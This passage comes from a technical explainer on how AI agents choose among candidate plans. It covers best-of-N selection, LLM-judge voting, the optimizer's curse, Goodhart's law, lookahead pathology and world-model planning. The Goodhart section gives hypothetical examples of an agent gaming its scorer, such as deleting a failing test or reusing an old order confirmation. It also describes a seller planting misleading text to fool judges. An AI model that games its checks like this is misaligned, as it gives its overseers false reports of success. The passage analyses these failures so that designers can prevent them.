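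Tasks differ in difficulty, so the correct procedure is to apply the coverage formula to each task with its own solve rate and then average the results. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small 2024 model, solved problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give a coverage of 96%. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

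Adding a second generator helps less than it would if models failed independently, because they tend to fail on the same tasks. The solve rates of two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, had a correlation of 0.80 across the MATH problems. Assuming independent failures, combining the two was predicted to gain 5 percentage points, but the actual gain was 1.6. Of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, 26 were not resolved by any of 175 submitted systems.

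### Choosing the highest score

Most best-of-N systems submit the highest-scoring plan rather than a random plan that scores above a threshold. Choosing the top score can make the success rate fall as N increases, even when the scores contain no random noise.

Suppose that 30% of an agent's kettle plans are correct and score 0.8. Another 5% order the white kettle with the misleading photograph and score 0.9. The remaining 65% fail visibly and score below 0.5. The system succeeds when at least one plan is correct and none orders the white kettle, so

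P(success) = 0.95^N − 0.65^N.

Success is 0.30 with one plan and peaks at 0.66 with six. It then falls to 0.44 with 16 plans and 0.08 with 50, as it becomes nearly certain that at least one candidate ordered the white kettle. Beyond six plans, more search still raises the winning score but lowers task success, which is called overoptimization.

The same scores work much better with a threshold. If the system accepts every plan that scores above 0.75 and picks one of them at random, all the correct plans pass, along with the few white-kettle plans. Success then approaches 0.30/0.35, or 0.86, and never declines.

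Iyengar proves the general result. If y is a score, and g_c(y) and g_w(y) are the densities of correct and wrong candidates at that score, the precision at y is

η(y) = p g_c(y) / (p g_c(y) + (1 − p) g_w(y)).

As N grows, the winning score moves towards the top of the range, and the success rate approaches the limit of η there, if that limit exists. Accepting plans above a threshold gives the average precision over all accepted plans, whereas choosing the maximum gives the precision among the highest scores. A scorer can therefore be accurate over most of its range and still perform badly in best-of-N because a few wrong plans score at the top.

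In practice, the top-scored plans are often better than average. On SWE-bench Verified, choosing the highest-scored patch beat every threshold that Iyengar tried when there were two or more attempts. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, choosing by the combined score of many judges and reward models gave 86–93% correct answers, compared with about 81% when choosing by judges' verdicts. But on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same combined score gave about 43%, less than the 46–49% from a single judge call. A selector that works well on one type of task may therefore work poorly on another.

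### Asking the judge again

Repeating an LLM judge's assessment averages out random errors but not shared ones, and a majority vote can make a shared error more certain.

Iyengar models this by giving each candidate its own probability q that a single judge call accepts it. A majority vote over many calls accepts nearly every candidate with q above one half and rejects nearly every candidate with q below it. Let T_k and F_k be the shares of correct and wrong candidates that pass a majority of k calls, where k is odd. Compared with a single call, k calls lower the limit on success exactly when

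F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1.

In other words, voting reduces precision if it raises the acceptance of wrong plans by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones.

In one of the paper's examples, 40% of candidates are correct. The judge always accepts 90% of the correct answers and always rejects the other 10%, so voting changes nothing for them. Among the wrong answers, 60% each pass 75% of calls, and the other 40% each pass 5% of calls. A single call therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers, while a majority vote over very many calls accepts 60%. Voting thus lowers the limit on success from 0.56 to 0.50.

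More false positives do not always have this effect. If each correct answer passes 60% of single calls, a vote over many calls accepts all of them, and the limit rises from 0.46 to 0.53 even though more wrong answers are accepted too. The condition describes only the limit for large N. With few candidates, extra calls also change how often the scorer rejects every candidate.

Both outcomes are plausible for real judges. Iyengar used published verdicts from eight LLM judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a 2024 model, and treated each call as if it went to a judge drawn at random from the eight.

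| Change from one call to nine | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct answers | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Tasks on which the limit moved | Fell on 61% | Rose on 86% |
| Change in success | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 points at N = 4, +4.8 at N = 64 |

On MATH-500, the judges shared many of their mistakes. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. Nine calls met the condition for lower precision there, but in practice this wasted computation and did little harm. The judges' mistakes on GPQA were easier to outvote.

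A stricter voting threshold may not solve the problem either. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) collected 16 whole-proof judgements on each solution to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. It used 100 other valid solutions to set a threshold that would wrongly reject at most about 5% of valid work. At least two of those solutions had received all 16 votes for rejection, so the threshold had to be higher than 16, which no solution could reach. The procedure therefore rejected none of the 58 invalid solutions in the test. Voting on individual proposed errors instead of the whole proof gave the scorer information that repeated whole-proof votes had not, and the procedure then rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions, along with two of 50 valid ones.

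### How far real scorers fall short

The gap between coverage and selection can be large. On the MATH problems, coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 98% as the number of samples grew, but the accuracy of majority voting stayed near 43% because the correct answer to many problems was not the most common one.

A scorer's false positive rate also depends on which model generates the candidates. Iyengar checked programs from 17 models with the original tests of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and then with a much larger set of tests. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o, a much stronger one. The rank correlation between a model's success rate and its false positive rate was 0.97. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes are harder for a fixed test suite to detect.

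Reward models that give numerical scores accepted more wrong answers from a larger generator mainly because of where the threshold was set. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. When the threshold was set separately for each generator, to accept 90% of that generator's correct answers, only nine of the 19 did. An agent that stops when a score is high enough therefore needs a new threshold when its generator is upgraded.

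Evaluations can also overstate how well a scorer will perform in search. A common measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. On SWE-bench Verified, the scorer's AUC was 0.79 when the comparison mixed patches from different issues, but 0.75 for patches to the same issue. The scorer tended to rate all patches for easy issues higher, which raised its AUC in the mixed comparison. This tendency doesn't help best-of-N, which compares only plans for the same task.

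Pooling data across tasks caused a larger error on GPQA. A forecast based on the judges' average accuracy predicted that using nine judge calls instead of one would raise success by 10.0 points at N = 64, but the true gain was 4.8. A forecast that kept each task's difficulty together with the judges' behaviour on that task predicted 4.6.

Iyengar uses these measurements in a planner called SPLIT, which divides a computing budget between generators, attempts and judge calls. The planner starts from a small pilot, typically 8–64 attempts per task, labelled for correctness. On new tasks in every setting, its best version came within about 0.8 points of the best division in hindsight. Each fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, fell short by 2.5 points or more in at least one setting.

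Its forecasts of actual success rates were weaker. For highest-score selection on SWE-bench Verified, the formula had an average error of 3.3 points, against 1.6 for a simple curve fitted to the pilot. The planner still does well because it only needs to rank the options correctly. The evidence on agents is limited to 16 attempts per issue, and the MATH tests of the planner used a simulated scorer.

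### The optimizer's curse

Another problem with numerical scores is that the winning score is usually too high, even when the scorer is right on average. Suppose each score equals a plan's true value plus random noise with a mean of zero. A plan can win because it is good or because its noise happened to be positive, so choosing the highest score favors plans with positive noise. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a study of business decisions.

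Their simplest illustration, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes, has three options that are all worth zero. If the noise in the estimates has a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three averages 0.85, all of it error. The average rises to 1.03 for four options and 1.77 for 16. If every plan has a true value of 0.60 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10, the winner will therefore score about 0.70 among four plans and about 0.78 among 16, so the extra search raises the winning score without finding a better plan.

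The excess shrinks when the options differ more in quality. In a correction to their original figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) report that if the true values of the three options are one noise standard deviation apart, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.54 on average, and the best option wins 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the excess is 0.07 and the best option wins 98% of the time. The original paper gave an excess of 0.22 for options one standard deviation apart, which understated how much of it remains at that spacing.

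The amount by which a score overstates a plan's value can differ from the loss caused by choosing that plan. Suppose plan X has a true value of 0.70 and a score of 0.66, while plan Y has a true value of 0.60 and a score of 0.75. The system picks Y, whose score is 0.15 too high, but the loss is 0.10, the difference between the plans' true values. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) makes this distinction in an analysis of marketing experiments. It finds that uncorrected estimates work well for choosing a winner, but the winner's estimate usually needs correcting to predict how it will perform.

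Picking the highest score does in fact help if the noise is unbiased, independent and equally large for every plan. For normally distributed values and noise, the expected true value of a plan with score u is

m + r(u − m), where r = σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²).

Here m is the mean of the plans' true values, σ_V is their standard deviation, and σ_X is the standard deviation of the noise. Since r is positive, a higher score always means a higher expected value. The table uses m = 0 and σ_V = 1.

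| Noise (σ_X) | Winner's score, N = 4 | Its true value, N = 4 | Winner's score, N = 16 | Its true value, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3.26 | 0.33 | 5.58 | 0.56 |

Even when the noise in the scores is three times as large as the real differences between plans, choosing the best-scored of 16 candidates gives a better plan than choosing from four. As the number of candidates grows, the winner's score becomes a less reliable estimate of its quality, but the chosen plan still improves.

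Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods for correcting the estimates, and the formula above is a simple case. The correction can change which plan ranks first if some scores are noisier than others. If all are equally noisy, it pulls them towards the average by the same proportion and keeps their order. Suppose plans average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the noise in a single judgement has a standard deviation of 0.3. A plan that scored 0.90 on one judgement has an expected value of 0.62. A plan that averaged 0.85 over 20 independent judgements has an expected value of 0.81, so it is the better choice.

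The curse also affects estimates inside a search tree. In *HAVER*, Nguyen, Barrett and Jun (2025) point out that the largest of several sample averages is biased upwards, particularly with many options or few samples. They note that Monte Carlo tree search has to estimate such maxima, and they propose averaging over the options that the data cannot distinguish from the best one. A research agent that keeps whichever model version has the highest validation result faces the same bias in every round.

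### When more candidates make the choice worse

More search can reduce task success only if the scoring errors do more than add equal, independent noise to every score. One possibility is a bias that favours a particular group of wrong plans, as with the white-kettle plans.

Even without such a bias, unequal noise in the scores can make best-of-N choose a wrong answer. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, compare the highest-scored correct answer with the highest-scored wrong one. If scores are normally distributed, the highest of n scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n), where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. The difference in means matters most when n is small, but the group with the larger σ gains an increasing advantage as n grows.

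Suppose correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. Success then rises at first and later falls towards zero. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ),

where c stands for correct and w for wrong. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, n* is about 7. Reducing the second standard deviation to 1.25 raises n* to about 3,000. Even a modest improvement in the consistency of scores for wrong answers can therefore move the decline far beyond any realistic search budget.

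Success can also fall at first and then recover as the number of candidates grows. This happens when correct answers' scores have a lower mean but a larger spread than those of incorrect ones. A trial with two or four candidates can therefore be a misleading guide to results with hundreds.

Yano and colleagues propose using n* to decide when to stop sampling. Since an agent has no labels showing which answers are correct, they fit two normal distributions to the scores and assume that the one with the higher mean belongs to the correct answers. This assumption would fail if the scorer gave wrong answers higher scores on average. Assuming normality can also cause errors, because the result depends on the rare scores at the top. When Iyengar replaced the measured tails of the SWE-bench scores with normal ones, the forecast for 16 attempts changed from 2.4 points too high to 7.4 points too low.

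*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which the scores are unbiased for plans of every quality. True values follow a standard normal distribution. The score is exact for very good and very bad plans, but for ordinary plans, with true values between −1 and 1, it contains noise with a variance of 4. Plans that score above 1 have an average true value of about 0.74. For plans that score above 4, the average is only about 0.32, because almost all of them are ordinary plans whose scores were raised by noise. The paper says this average approaches zero as the threshold increases. With normally distributed noise, however, it would eventually rise again towards a limit of 1, the upper end of the noisy range.

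Heavy-tailed error is a third cause of failure. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Kwa and colleagues write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X the error, and study the average V among plans whose score exceeds a rising threshold. If V and X are independent and the tail of X is sufficiently heavy compared with that of V, this average approaches the average for plans chosen at random, because a very high score most likely comes from an extreme error. If X has a light enough tail instead, and V has no upper bound, the average V grows without limit.

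This could happen to an agent that optimises code if its timer is faulty. Suppose the score is the measured speed-up, real improvements reach a factor of two, and in one run out of 1,000 the timer stops early and reports a factor of 500. The chance that such a run decides the outcome is 1.6% with 16 candidates and 63% with 1,000. When it does, the search has in effect picked a program at random.

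When scoring error is independent and heavy-tailed, selecting the best-scored plan is no better or worse than choosing at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this the weak form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the strong form, further optimization of the measure damages the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the difference between the measure and the goal.

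There is little evidence that reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues tested two small open reward models on random text, text from a chat model and high-scoring inputs found by automated search. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and neither model was built to score agents. Many agent scorers also have a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, which rules out heavy tails in the strict sense. A bounded scorer can still give wrong plans its maximum score, as in the example of the misleading photograph.

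Light tails guarantee good results only if the error is independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues think such independence is unlikely in practice. Earlier experiments found that strong optimization against reward models lowers true performance. Kwa and colleagues prefer the explanation that features that produce a large positive error also tend to make an answer worse. For example, the shopping agent's plan B scores too high and fails for the same reason, which is that the photograph shows a red kettle but the actual kettle is white.

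### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimizing a measure can break its connection to a goal. The four often occur together and call for different responses in a planning system.

Regressional Goodhart generalizes the optimizer's curse. Selecting for a high score also selects for positive noise, so the best-scored of 16 equally good plans looks much better than it is. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents, describes it as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to handle because Bayesian reasoning can correct for it.

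In extremal Goodhart, selecting for high scores leads to cases unlike those in which the score was a good guide. One cause is that the relationship between the score and plan quality was only approximate. Suppose a value model learned from shopping plans of up to ten steps, in which visiting another product page usually improved the choice. A wide search may produce a 60-step plan that visits every page in the shop, and the model may rate it highly even though the agent runs out of time before paying.

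The other cause is a real change in the relationship between the measure and the goal. Among programs that give the right output, a faster one is normally better. But below a certain running time, the only programs left are those that skip the calculation and return a stored answer. *Embedded Agency* considers this form harder to anticipate than the regressional one, since everything may look normal until the search reaches the point where the relationship changes. Testing the scorer on typical plans would not reveal the problem in advance.

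Causal Goodhart requires an action that changes the measure without achieving the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant compare it to a teacher who changes students' grades without improving their learning. A coding agent does the same if its plan deletes the one failing test out of ten, which raises the pass rate from 90% to 100% but leaves the program no better.

An action can also interfere at an intermediate point between the outcome and the score. In the kettle task, a successful order normally leads to a confirmation page, which leads to a high score. A plan that opens the confirmation page from last month's order of a red kettle gets the high score without buying anything. Correcting the score for noise would not help in either case. The designer has to keep the tests out of the agent's reach, or make the scorer check that the order is new.

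Adversarial Goodhart involves someone with a different goal from the agent's. A seller who knows that shopping agents use LLM judges could write "verified cheapest red kettle" in the description of a white one. The judge's errors are then no longer random with respect to the agent's search, because the seller has placed them where they will affect the agent's choice. Generating more plans gives the agent more chances to find the misleading page.

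A designer can create the same problem by rewarding the generator. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed the snakes. Suppose a developer trains the generator on the scorer's ratings, and the scorer tends to accept plans that end with a confident statement that all requirements are met. Training will make such statements more common in wrong plans as well as correct ones. The scorer will then accept a larger share of wrong plans than before, so a limit on success calculated from its old false positive rate will be too optimistic.

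## Theory: scores on unfinished plans and imagined outcomes

In best-of-N, a scoring error can make the agent lose a correct plan only at the final choice. A search that scores unfinished plans chooses at every step, and beam search deletes the plans it rejects. If the only correct plan has an independent 90% chance of surviving each cut, it has a 35% chance of surviving ten, and once it is deleted, coverage is zero. Best-first search can still return to the correct plan unless it first runs out of budget or stops at a wrong one.

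### Greedy choice, wide beams and lookahead

A greedy agent takes the action with the highest score at each step. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model reasoning step by step behaves this way, and they prove three propositions about the consequences. In their setting, each action leads to exactly one next state and gives a reward, and the return of a plan is the sum of its rewards over H steps. A step score û(s, a) rates action a in state s and need not reflect any later reward.

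- Greedy choice can be arbitrarily bad. For any score that ranks one action above another, any H of at least 2 and any amount M, there is an environment in which the greedy agent earns 0 and the best plan earns at least M.
- No fixed beam width cures this. For any width B, there is an environment and a score for which beam search drops the only optimal plan after the first action, and earns 0 instead of M.
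- One step of true lookahead can cure it. In some environments, every agent that relies on step scores alone earns 0, while an agent that simulates what follows each action, using the real transitions and rewards, earns the maximum.

A small invented tree shows all three. A shop's homepage offers four actions, and each leads to a page whose only button places an order.

| First action | Step score | What the button orders | Reward |
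|---|---|---|---|
| Click the "red kettle deals" banner | 0.9 | A white kettle | 0 |
| Search for "red kettle" | 0.8 | A white kettle | 0 |
| Open "bestselling kettles" | 0.7 | A 45-dollar kettle | 0 |
| Open the colour filter | 0.4 | The cheapest red kettle | M |

The greedy agent clicks the banner and earns 0. A beam of two keeps the banner and the search, a beam of three adds the bestsellers, and both also earn 0. A beam of four would keep the filter, but one more misleading link with a score of 0.5 would push it out. The lookahead agent simulates each action together with the order that follows, finds that only the filter leads to M, and opens the filter. If the task can only succeed or fail, M is 1, and in the worst case the agent is certain to fail a task it could have completed.

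"One step" in the proof covers two rewards, one for the candidate action and one for the action after it. Under the definition in the paper's appendix, where a lookahead of depth k adds up k rewards, the agent in the example needs a depth of two. The appendix also shows how lookahead fails when rewards arrive too late for it. If the order took one more page, all four actions would look worthless to this agent, and a tie-break by step score would send it back to the banner. In the worst case, a lookahead of depth k loses at least

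R_max × ⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋,

where R_max is the largest reward for a single step and the brackets mean rounding down. In a task of 21 steps, that is ten such rewards for a depth of one, five for a depth of three and two for a depth of nine.

These are worst-case results from an environment built to defeat the score, so they don't show how often real scores fail this way. The lookahead agent also has more information, because it alone receives the real rewards. If the step score were an accurate value estimate, equal to the best return still available after each action, the filter would score M and greedy choice would be optimal without lookahead. The propositions therefore apply to scores that leave out later consequences.

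### Experiments on knowledge graphs

Wang and colleagues tested the argument on knowledge graphs, databases in which named relations link entities such as people and places. An agent answers a question by starting at an entity that the question mentions and following links until it reaches the answer. Every question came with a part of the graph that contained at least one valid path, so the agent could not fail for lack of information. The researchers kept the language model, the agent software and the evaluation signal fixed and changed only the planning strategy:

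- Single step takes the link with the highest step score.
- Beam search keeps the eight partial paths with the highest total step scores.
- Lookahead follows each link for two steps and adds up the scores.
- FLARE, the paper's own method, runs 16 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search to a depth of three. A language model compares whole simulated paths, and the search backs up its ratings. The agent then follows one link and plans again.

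As questions required longer paths, accuracy fell quickly for single-step and beam search and more slowly for lookahead. To find out where the searches went wrong, the researchers marked a first link as a trap if it ranked near the top by step score but led to a region from which the answer was unreachable or much further away, while at least one other first link still led to the answer. Accuracy in the table is for CWQ, whose questions mostly need two to four links, and is averaged over four models and two agent frameworks. The other columns combine three question sets.

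| Strategy | Chose a trap first | Average step of first error | Recovered after an error | Accuracy on CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 71.8% |

Beam search chose traps more often than the greedy agent. The researchers attribute this to adding up step scores, which amplifies the scores' bias toward links that look relevant. The strategies performed equally well when the researchers forced a correct first link, and all of them failed when the researchers forced a trap. That last result is hard to reconcile with the table. Even with the smallest model, beam search answered at least 51% of CWQ questions, but it could have answered at most 28% if it chose a trap on 72% of them and every trap led to failure. The trap rates presumably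 come from a selected subset of questions.

FLARE changed both the number and the kind of failures. In a manual review of failed runs, early trap mistakes were the main problem for single-step and beam search, while FLARE's remaining failures more often involved looping or stopping too soon. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, a standard agent succeeded on 61.3% of tasks, the same agent with beam search on 66.7%, and with FLARE on 77.8%. A model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before acting reached 77.4%, which is within one task of FLARE on 200 tasks. This fits the point that training can build information about later consequences into the choice of each step.

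The assumptions about the environment in these experiments limit the results more than the age of the models, which all date from 2024. The agent knew exactly where each link led and had a useful evaluation signal for the paths it simulated, but on a live website it may have neither that knowledge nor such a signal.

### When looking further ahead makes decisions worse

Lookahead works in the kettle tree because it reaches the real rewards. Most searches stop before that and score the states they have reached. Research on game-playing programs around 1980 found that searching deeper in this way can lead to worse decisions, an effect known as game-tree pathology.

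Such programs use minimax, which scores the positions at a chosen depth and passes the scores up the tree, taking the highest where the program moves and the lowest where the opponent moves. Deeper search made chess programs stronger, and researchers tried to explain why with mathematical models. *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) recounts that Nau in 1979 and Beal in 1980 found the reverse in their models, where minimax amplified the errors in the scores.

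The following example outlines the derivation in Nau (1983), *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*. A game has two moves in every position, and a crude scorer gives a 1 to every winning position and, by independent mistakes, to half of the losing ones. Each scored position has at least a 50% chance of a 1. One level up, the program takes the higher of two scores, so the chance of a 1 is at least 1 − 0.5², or 75%. At the next level up, the opponent takes the lower of two, which gives 0.75², or 56%. Each further pair of levels raises the figure, to 65%, 77%, 90% and then 98% after ten levels. Nearly every available move now scores 1 whatever its real value, so the program is choosing at random.

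Nau's theorem covers any scorer that gives every position some minimum chance of the top score, with only limited dependence on the scores of other positions at the same depth. After an allowance for that dependence, pathology follows if the chance exceeds the solution between 0 and 1 of

x = (1 − (1 − x)^b)^b,

where b is the number of moves per position. The threshold is 0.38 for two moves and falls towards zero as b grows, so trees with many branches meet the condition easily.

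Nau also ran simulations of a board game invented by Judea Pearl. Each square is randomly given a value of 1 or −1. On each turn, a player cuts the board into b strips and keeps one, and the last remaining square decides the winner. The scorer rates a board by its share of favourable squares. In a second version, nearby squares have related values. The table shows the share of correct choices between a winning and a losing move with six moves left. Each entry is based on 3,200 games.

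| Search depth | Random squares, b = 2 | Random squares, b = 6 | Related squares, b = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.9% | 61.9% | 98.5% |
| 2 | 80.6% | 60.2% | 99.6% |
| 3 | 82.5% | 59.2% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 83.3% | 56.5% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With random squares and six branches, each extra level of search made the program's choices closer to random, until it searched to within one move of the end and made no mistakes. Deeper search helped throughout when the squares were related. In chess, a move changes the position only slightly, so neighbouring positions tend to be about equally strong. Nau suggests this is one reason deeper search doesn't make chess programs play worse.

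Early endings can also prevent pathology. According to Nau, Pearl showed that scoring errors in a certain class of games must shrink by more than half with each extra level to avoid pathology, but that the problem disappears if the game can end at any level. Deeper search then finds more positions whose value is certain. Abramson (1985), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, got the same benefit without changing the rules by giving the board game a scorer that recognised some forced wins in mid-game, such as a complete row of 1s. The new scorer avoided pathology in every configuration he tested where the simple count of squares behaved pathologically.

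A third explanation concerns how error is modelled. Beal assumed that a scorer mistakes a win for a loss equally often at every depth. *Pathology in heuristic search* (Luštrek, 2008) replaced wins and losses with numerical values and added normally distributed noise. Positions deeper in the tree are then more often clearly won or lost, so noise is less likely to make a win look like a loss or the reverse. This change alone removed the pathology, even when neighbouring positions had unrelated values, but the pathology returned when scores could take only a few distinct values.

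Nau, Luštrek and colleagues later brought the explanations together in *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010). Pathology was strongest when there were many branches, neighbouring positions were unrelated and scores were coarse, and it did occur in some parts of chess. An agent with many possible actions and only two or three possible scores meets two of these conditions, although it usually has no opponent.

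### Backing up the best score or the average

Without an opponent, the search takes the maximum score at every level of the tree, so errors accumulate upward. If a scorer has an independent 10% chance of accepting each wrong plan, a branch with 16 finished plans, all wrong, has an 81% chance of containing at least one that it accepts.

Numerical scores bias search toward large branches. Suppose two branches contain plans that all have the same true value, and each score has independent normal noise. One branch has two finished plans and the other has 16. On average, the best score in the smaller branch is too high by 0.56 standard deviations of the noise, and the best score in the larger branch is too high by 1.77. The highest of the 18 scores is in the larger branch 89% of the time (16/18). This is the optimizer's curse again, but here it inflates the larger branch's best score more.

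The larger branch can have the higher best score even when its plans are worse. If plans are worth 0.60 in the larger branch and 0.70 in the smaller one, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10, the expected best scores are 0.78 and 0.76. Search tends to create such imbalances because a branch with a lucky early score receives more of the budget, which gives it more leaves and so a higher maximum. When plans within a branch differ in quality, part of the increase is real, since a wider search finds better plans. Scoring the best plan from each branch again can separate this real gain from the effect of noise. If the noise in the new score is independent, it no longer favours the larger branch.

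Averages don't have this bias. In the example with equal branches, both averages are correct in expectation, with standard errors of 0.71 and 0.25 times the standard deviation of the noise. However, an average estimates the result of picking a plan from the branch at random, and the agent doesn't pick at random. If one of 16 plans succeeds and scores 1 while the others score 0, the branch averages 0.06. It ranks below a branch in which every plan has a 30% chance of success, even though the agent could execute the plan that works.

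Monte Carlo tree search reduces this problem by visiting better actions more often, which pulls the average towards the best result, but the correction can be slow. *Asymmetric Move Selection Strategies in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Liu and Tsuruoka, 2016) describes a tree in which the best plan turns right at every step and earns 1. If the tree is ten steps deep, turning left at the first step earns 0.9, at the second 0.8, and so on down to 0. Results get worse the further the search follows the best path, until it reaches the final leaf, so it spends most of its time on the left.

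Averaging can also cause pathology. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, studied artificial two-player games in which they could set the proportion of inferior moves that lose the game. With depth, the share of winning positions below a winning move and below a losing move converges to the same value. A search that explores both moves evenly and averages the scores eventually cannot tell them apart, even if every score is exact. The proof requires an extremely strong preference for exploration, but in simulations with imperfect scores the effect appeared with much weaker preferences. More search reduced accuracy in every configuration tested when all inferior moves lost the game, but the effect almost vanished when only half did. They recommend plotting decision quality against search budget before relying on Monte-Carlo tree search in a new application.

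Taking the maximum is therefore better when scores are nearly exact, and averaging is better when they are noisy. This fits the advice of Wei and colleagues to use maxima for program tests and averages for mathematics.

### Planning on predicted outcomes

An agent on a live website often cannot test an action before taking it. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) introduces WebDreamer, which uses a language model to simulate the site. For each candidate action, the model writes a short prediction of what will change. It then proposes a next action from that imagined state, predicts the result, and repeats these steps to a set depth. A language model scores the imagined sequences, and the agent executes the first action of the highest-scoring one.

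In the kettle task, the simulator might predict that a search for "red kettle" opens a list of red kettles, because such searches usually do. The scorer then rates a page that does not exist. It cannot detect the white kettle however good it is, because the description leaves the kettle out. The score of action a has two sources of error,

U(a) = V(a) + E_sim(a) + E_score(a),

where V is the action's true value, E_sim is the error from the predicted outcome, and E_score is the error in judging that prediction. Choosing the highest U favours actions whose results the simulator overrates. With 16 equally good actions and independent normal errors with standard deviations of 0.20 for the simulator and 0.15 for the scorer, the winner's score is too high by 0.44 on average. The simulator accounts for 0.28 of that.

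Longer simulations add more error, since each prediction builds on the last. If each prediction has a 90% chance of being right, all five in a sequence are right 59% of the time. Wang and colleagues' guarantee for lookahead assumes the true transitions, so it doesn't apply to simulated ones. If a simulator wrongly predicts a red kettle behind the banner in their type of tree, the lookahead agent is as wrong as the greedy one.

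*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) provides the most direct measurement with language models, using a multiplayer strategy game. At each movement phase, an agent sampled several candidate actions, a language model predicted the board after each, and the agent took the action with the best prediction. When the model was not given the other players' actions, considering more candidates increased the predicted gain but not the real one. Whole plans made using the model also succeeded far less often, when run in the game engine, than plans made using the engine itself. Choosing by prediction helped mainly when the model was given every player's actions, which suggests that missing information, as well as faulty prediction, caused much of the error.

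*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compared simulators in one small environment. The planner looked ahead, chose an action and executed it in the real environment.

| Method | Score | Planning time per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Lookahead with a verified program | 7.5 | 0.03 s |
| Simple rule, no lookahead | 5.0 | 0.00 s |
| Random actions | 3.8 | – |
| Lookahead with a language model | 0.0 | 86 s |

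The verified program reproduced the environment exactly, so planning with it scored the same as planning with the environment itself. Planning with the language model did worse than random actions, but the comparison has weaknesses. Because of cost, the planner looked only two steps ahead with the language model, compared with three for the program. When the software could not read the model's reply, the planner assumed that the action changed nothing. According to the paper, its conclusion does not depend on how often this happened. But if unreadable replies were common, the model's score of zero would reflect its output format more than the quality of its predictions.

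Studies of robot planning measure the effect in more detail, although their simulators predict visual features instead of text. Many of these planners use the cross-entropy method, which samples action sequences, keeps those with the best predicted results, and samples new ones around them. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) found that such planners fail in two ways. When the simulator's errors are small, the planner fails because the search never sampled the right action, which a larger search can fix. Away from the training data, the errors grow and the planner selects the actions that the simulator overrates most. A larger search then makes the problem worse by exploiting the errors further.

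In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026), planning for longer increased the simulator's confidence but produced worse plans. The paper tested 13 combinations of simulator, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14–68% of the problems that an earlier plan in the same search had solved. Scores based on the simulator's own predictions could not distinguish the bad plans from the good ones. A separate small network could distinguish them by estimating which actions would have produced the predicted states. Penalising plans whose actual actions disagreed with this estimate raised success on one task from 39% to 76%.

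Simulating further ahead can improve planning. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), planners that received no real observations after the first succeeded in 23% of episodes when they simulated five steps ahead and in 36% when they simulated thirty. The short simulations ended too far from the target for their scores to be informative, and the benefit of fixing this outweighed the additional prediction error.

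A simulator's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness for search, because errors on actions the agent would never choose are harmless, but a single error that makes a bad plan look good can determine which plan the agent picks. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) found that improvements in planning followed a decision-based measure more closely than they followed prediction error. It recommends testing simulators on fixed sets of candidate plans that researchers have also executed for real.

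## Experiments that set the scorer's accuracy

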